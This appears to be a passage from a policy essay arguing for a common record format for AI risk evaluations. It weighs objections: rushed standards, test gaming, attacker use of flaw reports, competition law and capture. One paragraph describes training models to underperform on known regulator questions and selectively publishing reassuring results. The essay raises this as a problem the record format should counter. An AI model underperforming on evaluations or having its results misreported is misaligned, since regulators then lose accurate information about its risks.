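The record itself could be standardised now, because Batzner's format can gain fields without anyone rewriting old entries. AI may be changing too fast to standardise risk categories and thresholds, which labs are still revising. Deadlines can make this problem worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for AI standards. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, the standards bodies can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Companies could then spend years following a text with known faults.

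Labs can also game fixed tests. A lab that knows which questions regulators will ask can train its model to do badly on them, or choose the answer format that gives the most reassuring score. A common record can standardise how a test is described without fixing its questions, so evaluators can keep the questions private and replace them. This only partly solves the problem, because a lab could still run five tests and publish only the most reassuring result. Issuing a record number before each test would expose missing results, though a lab could still run unrecorded tests first.

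Shared records could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that labs leave hazardous details out of public reports, show those details to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party in the report. That works for test questions, as long as readers trust the third party. Reports of unfixed flaws are more dangerous, since a central store of them would be an obvious target. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports by default, but this leaves researchers without an archive they could use to count flaws or check how reporters classified them.

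Competition law is an obstacle if companies agree on how to act on a shared classification, as GARM's members found. A record that leaves each lab to make its own decisions should be legally safer, particularly if labs file it with a public body instead of exchanging it privately. A joint promise to delay any model above a certain score would look much more like an agreement to restrict supply. No court has ruled on either arrangement for AI labs, so this distinction is plausible but untested. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by authorising the scheme.

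The reply to fears of capture is the weakest of the replies. Having several funders protects a custodian from losing all its money at once, but the funders might all be large labs, or governments with similar interests. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favour organisations with the staff to process them, and that they mostly consulted North American and European organisations. Public standards bodies face similar doubts. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on the committee writing the AI Act's standards. Reserved seats for outsiders and published votes would help, but a small organisation still couldn't send someone to every meeting.

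People may also learn more from several competing schemes than from one, which is the best argument for letting labs keep different frameworks. But a common record doesn't require common categories. As Majumdar explains, people can apply their own classifications to AVID's reports while working from the same evidence. Labs could do the same with test results, and keep different thresholds for as long as they had reasons to. Someone would still have to maintain the mappings between schemes, and a mapping can't supply a count that one of the schemes never collected.
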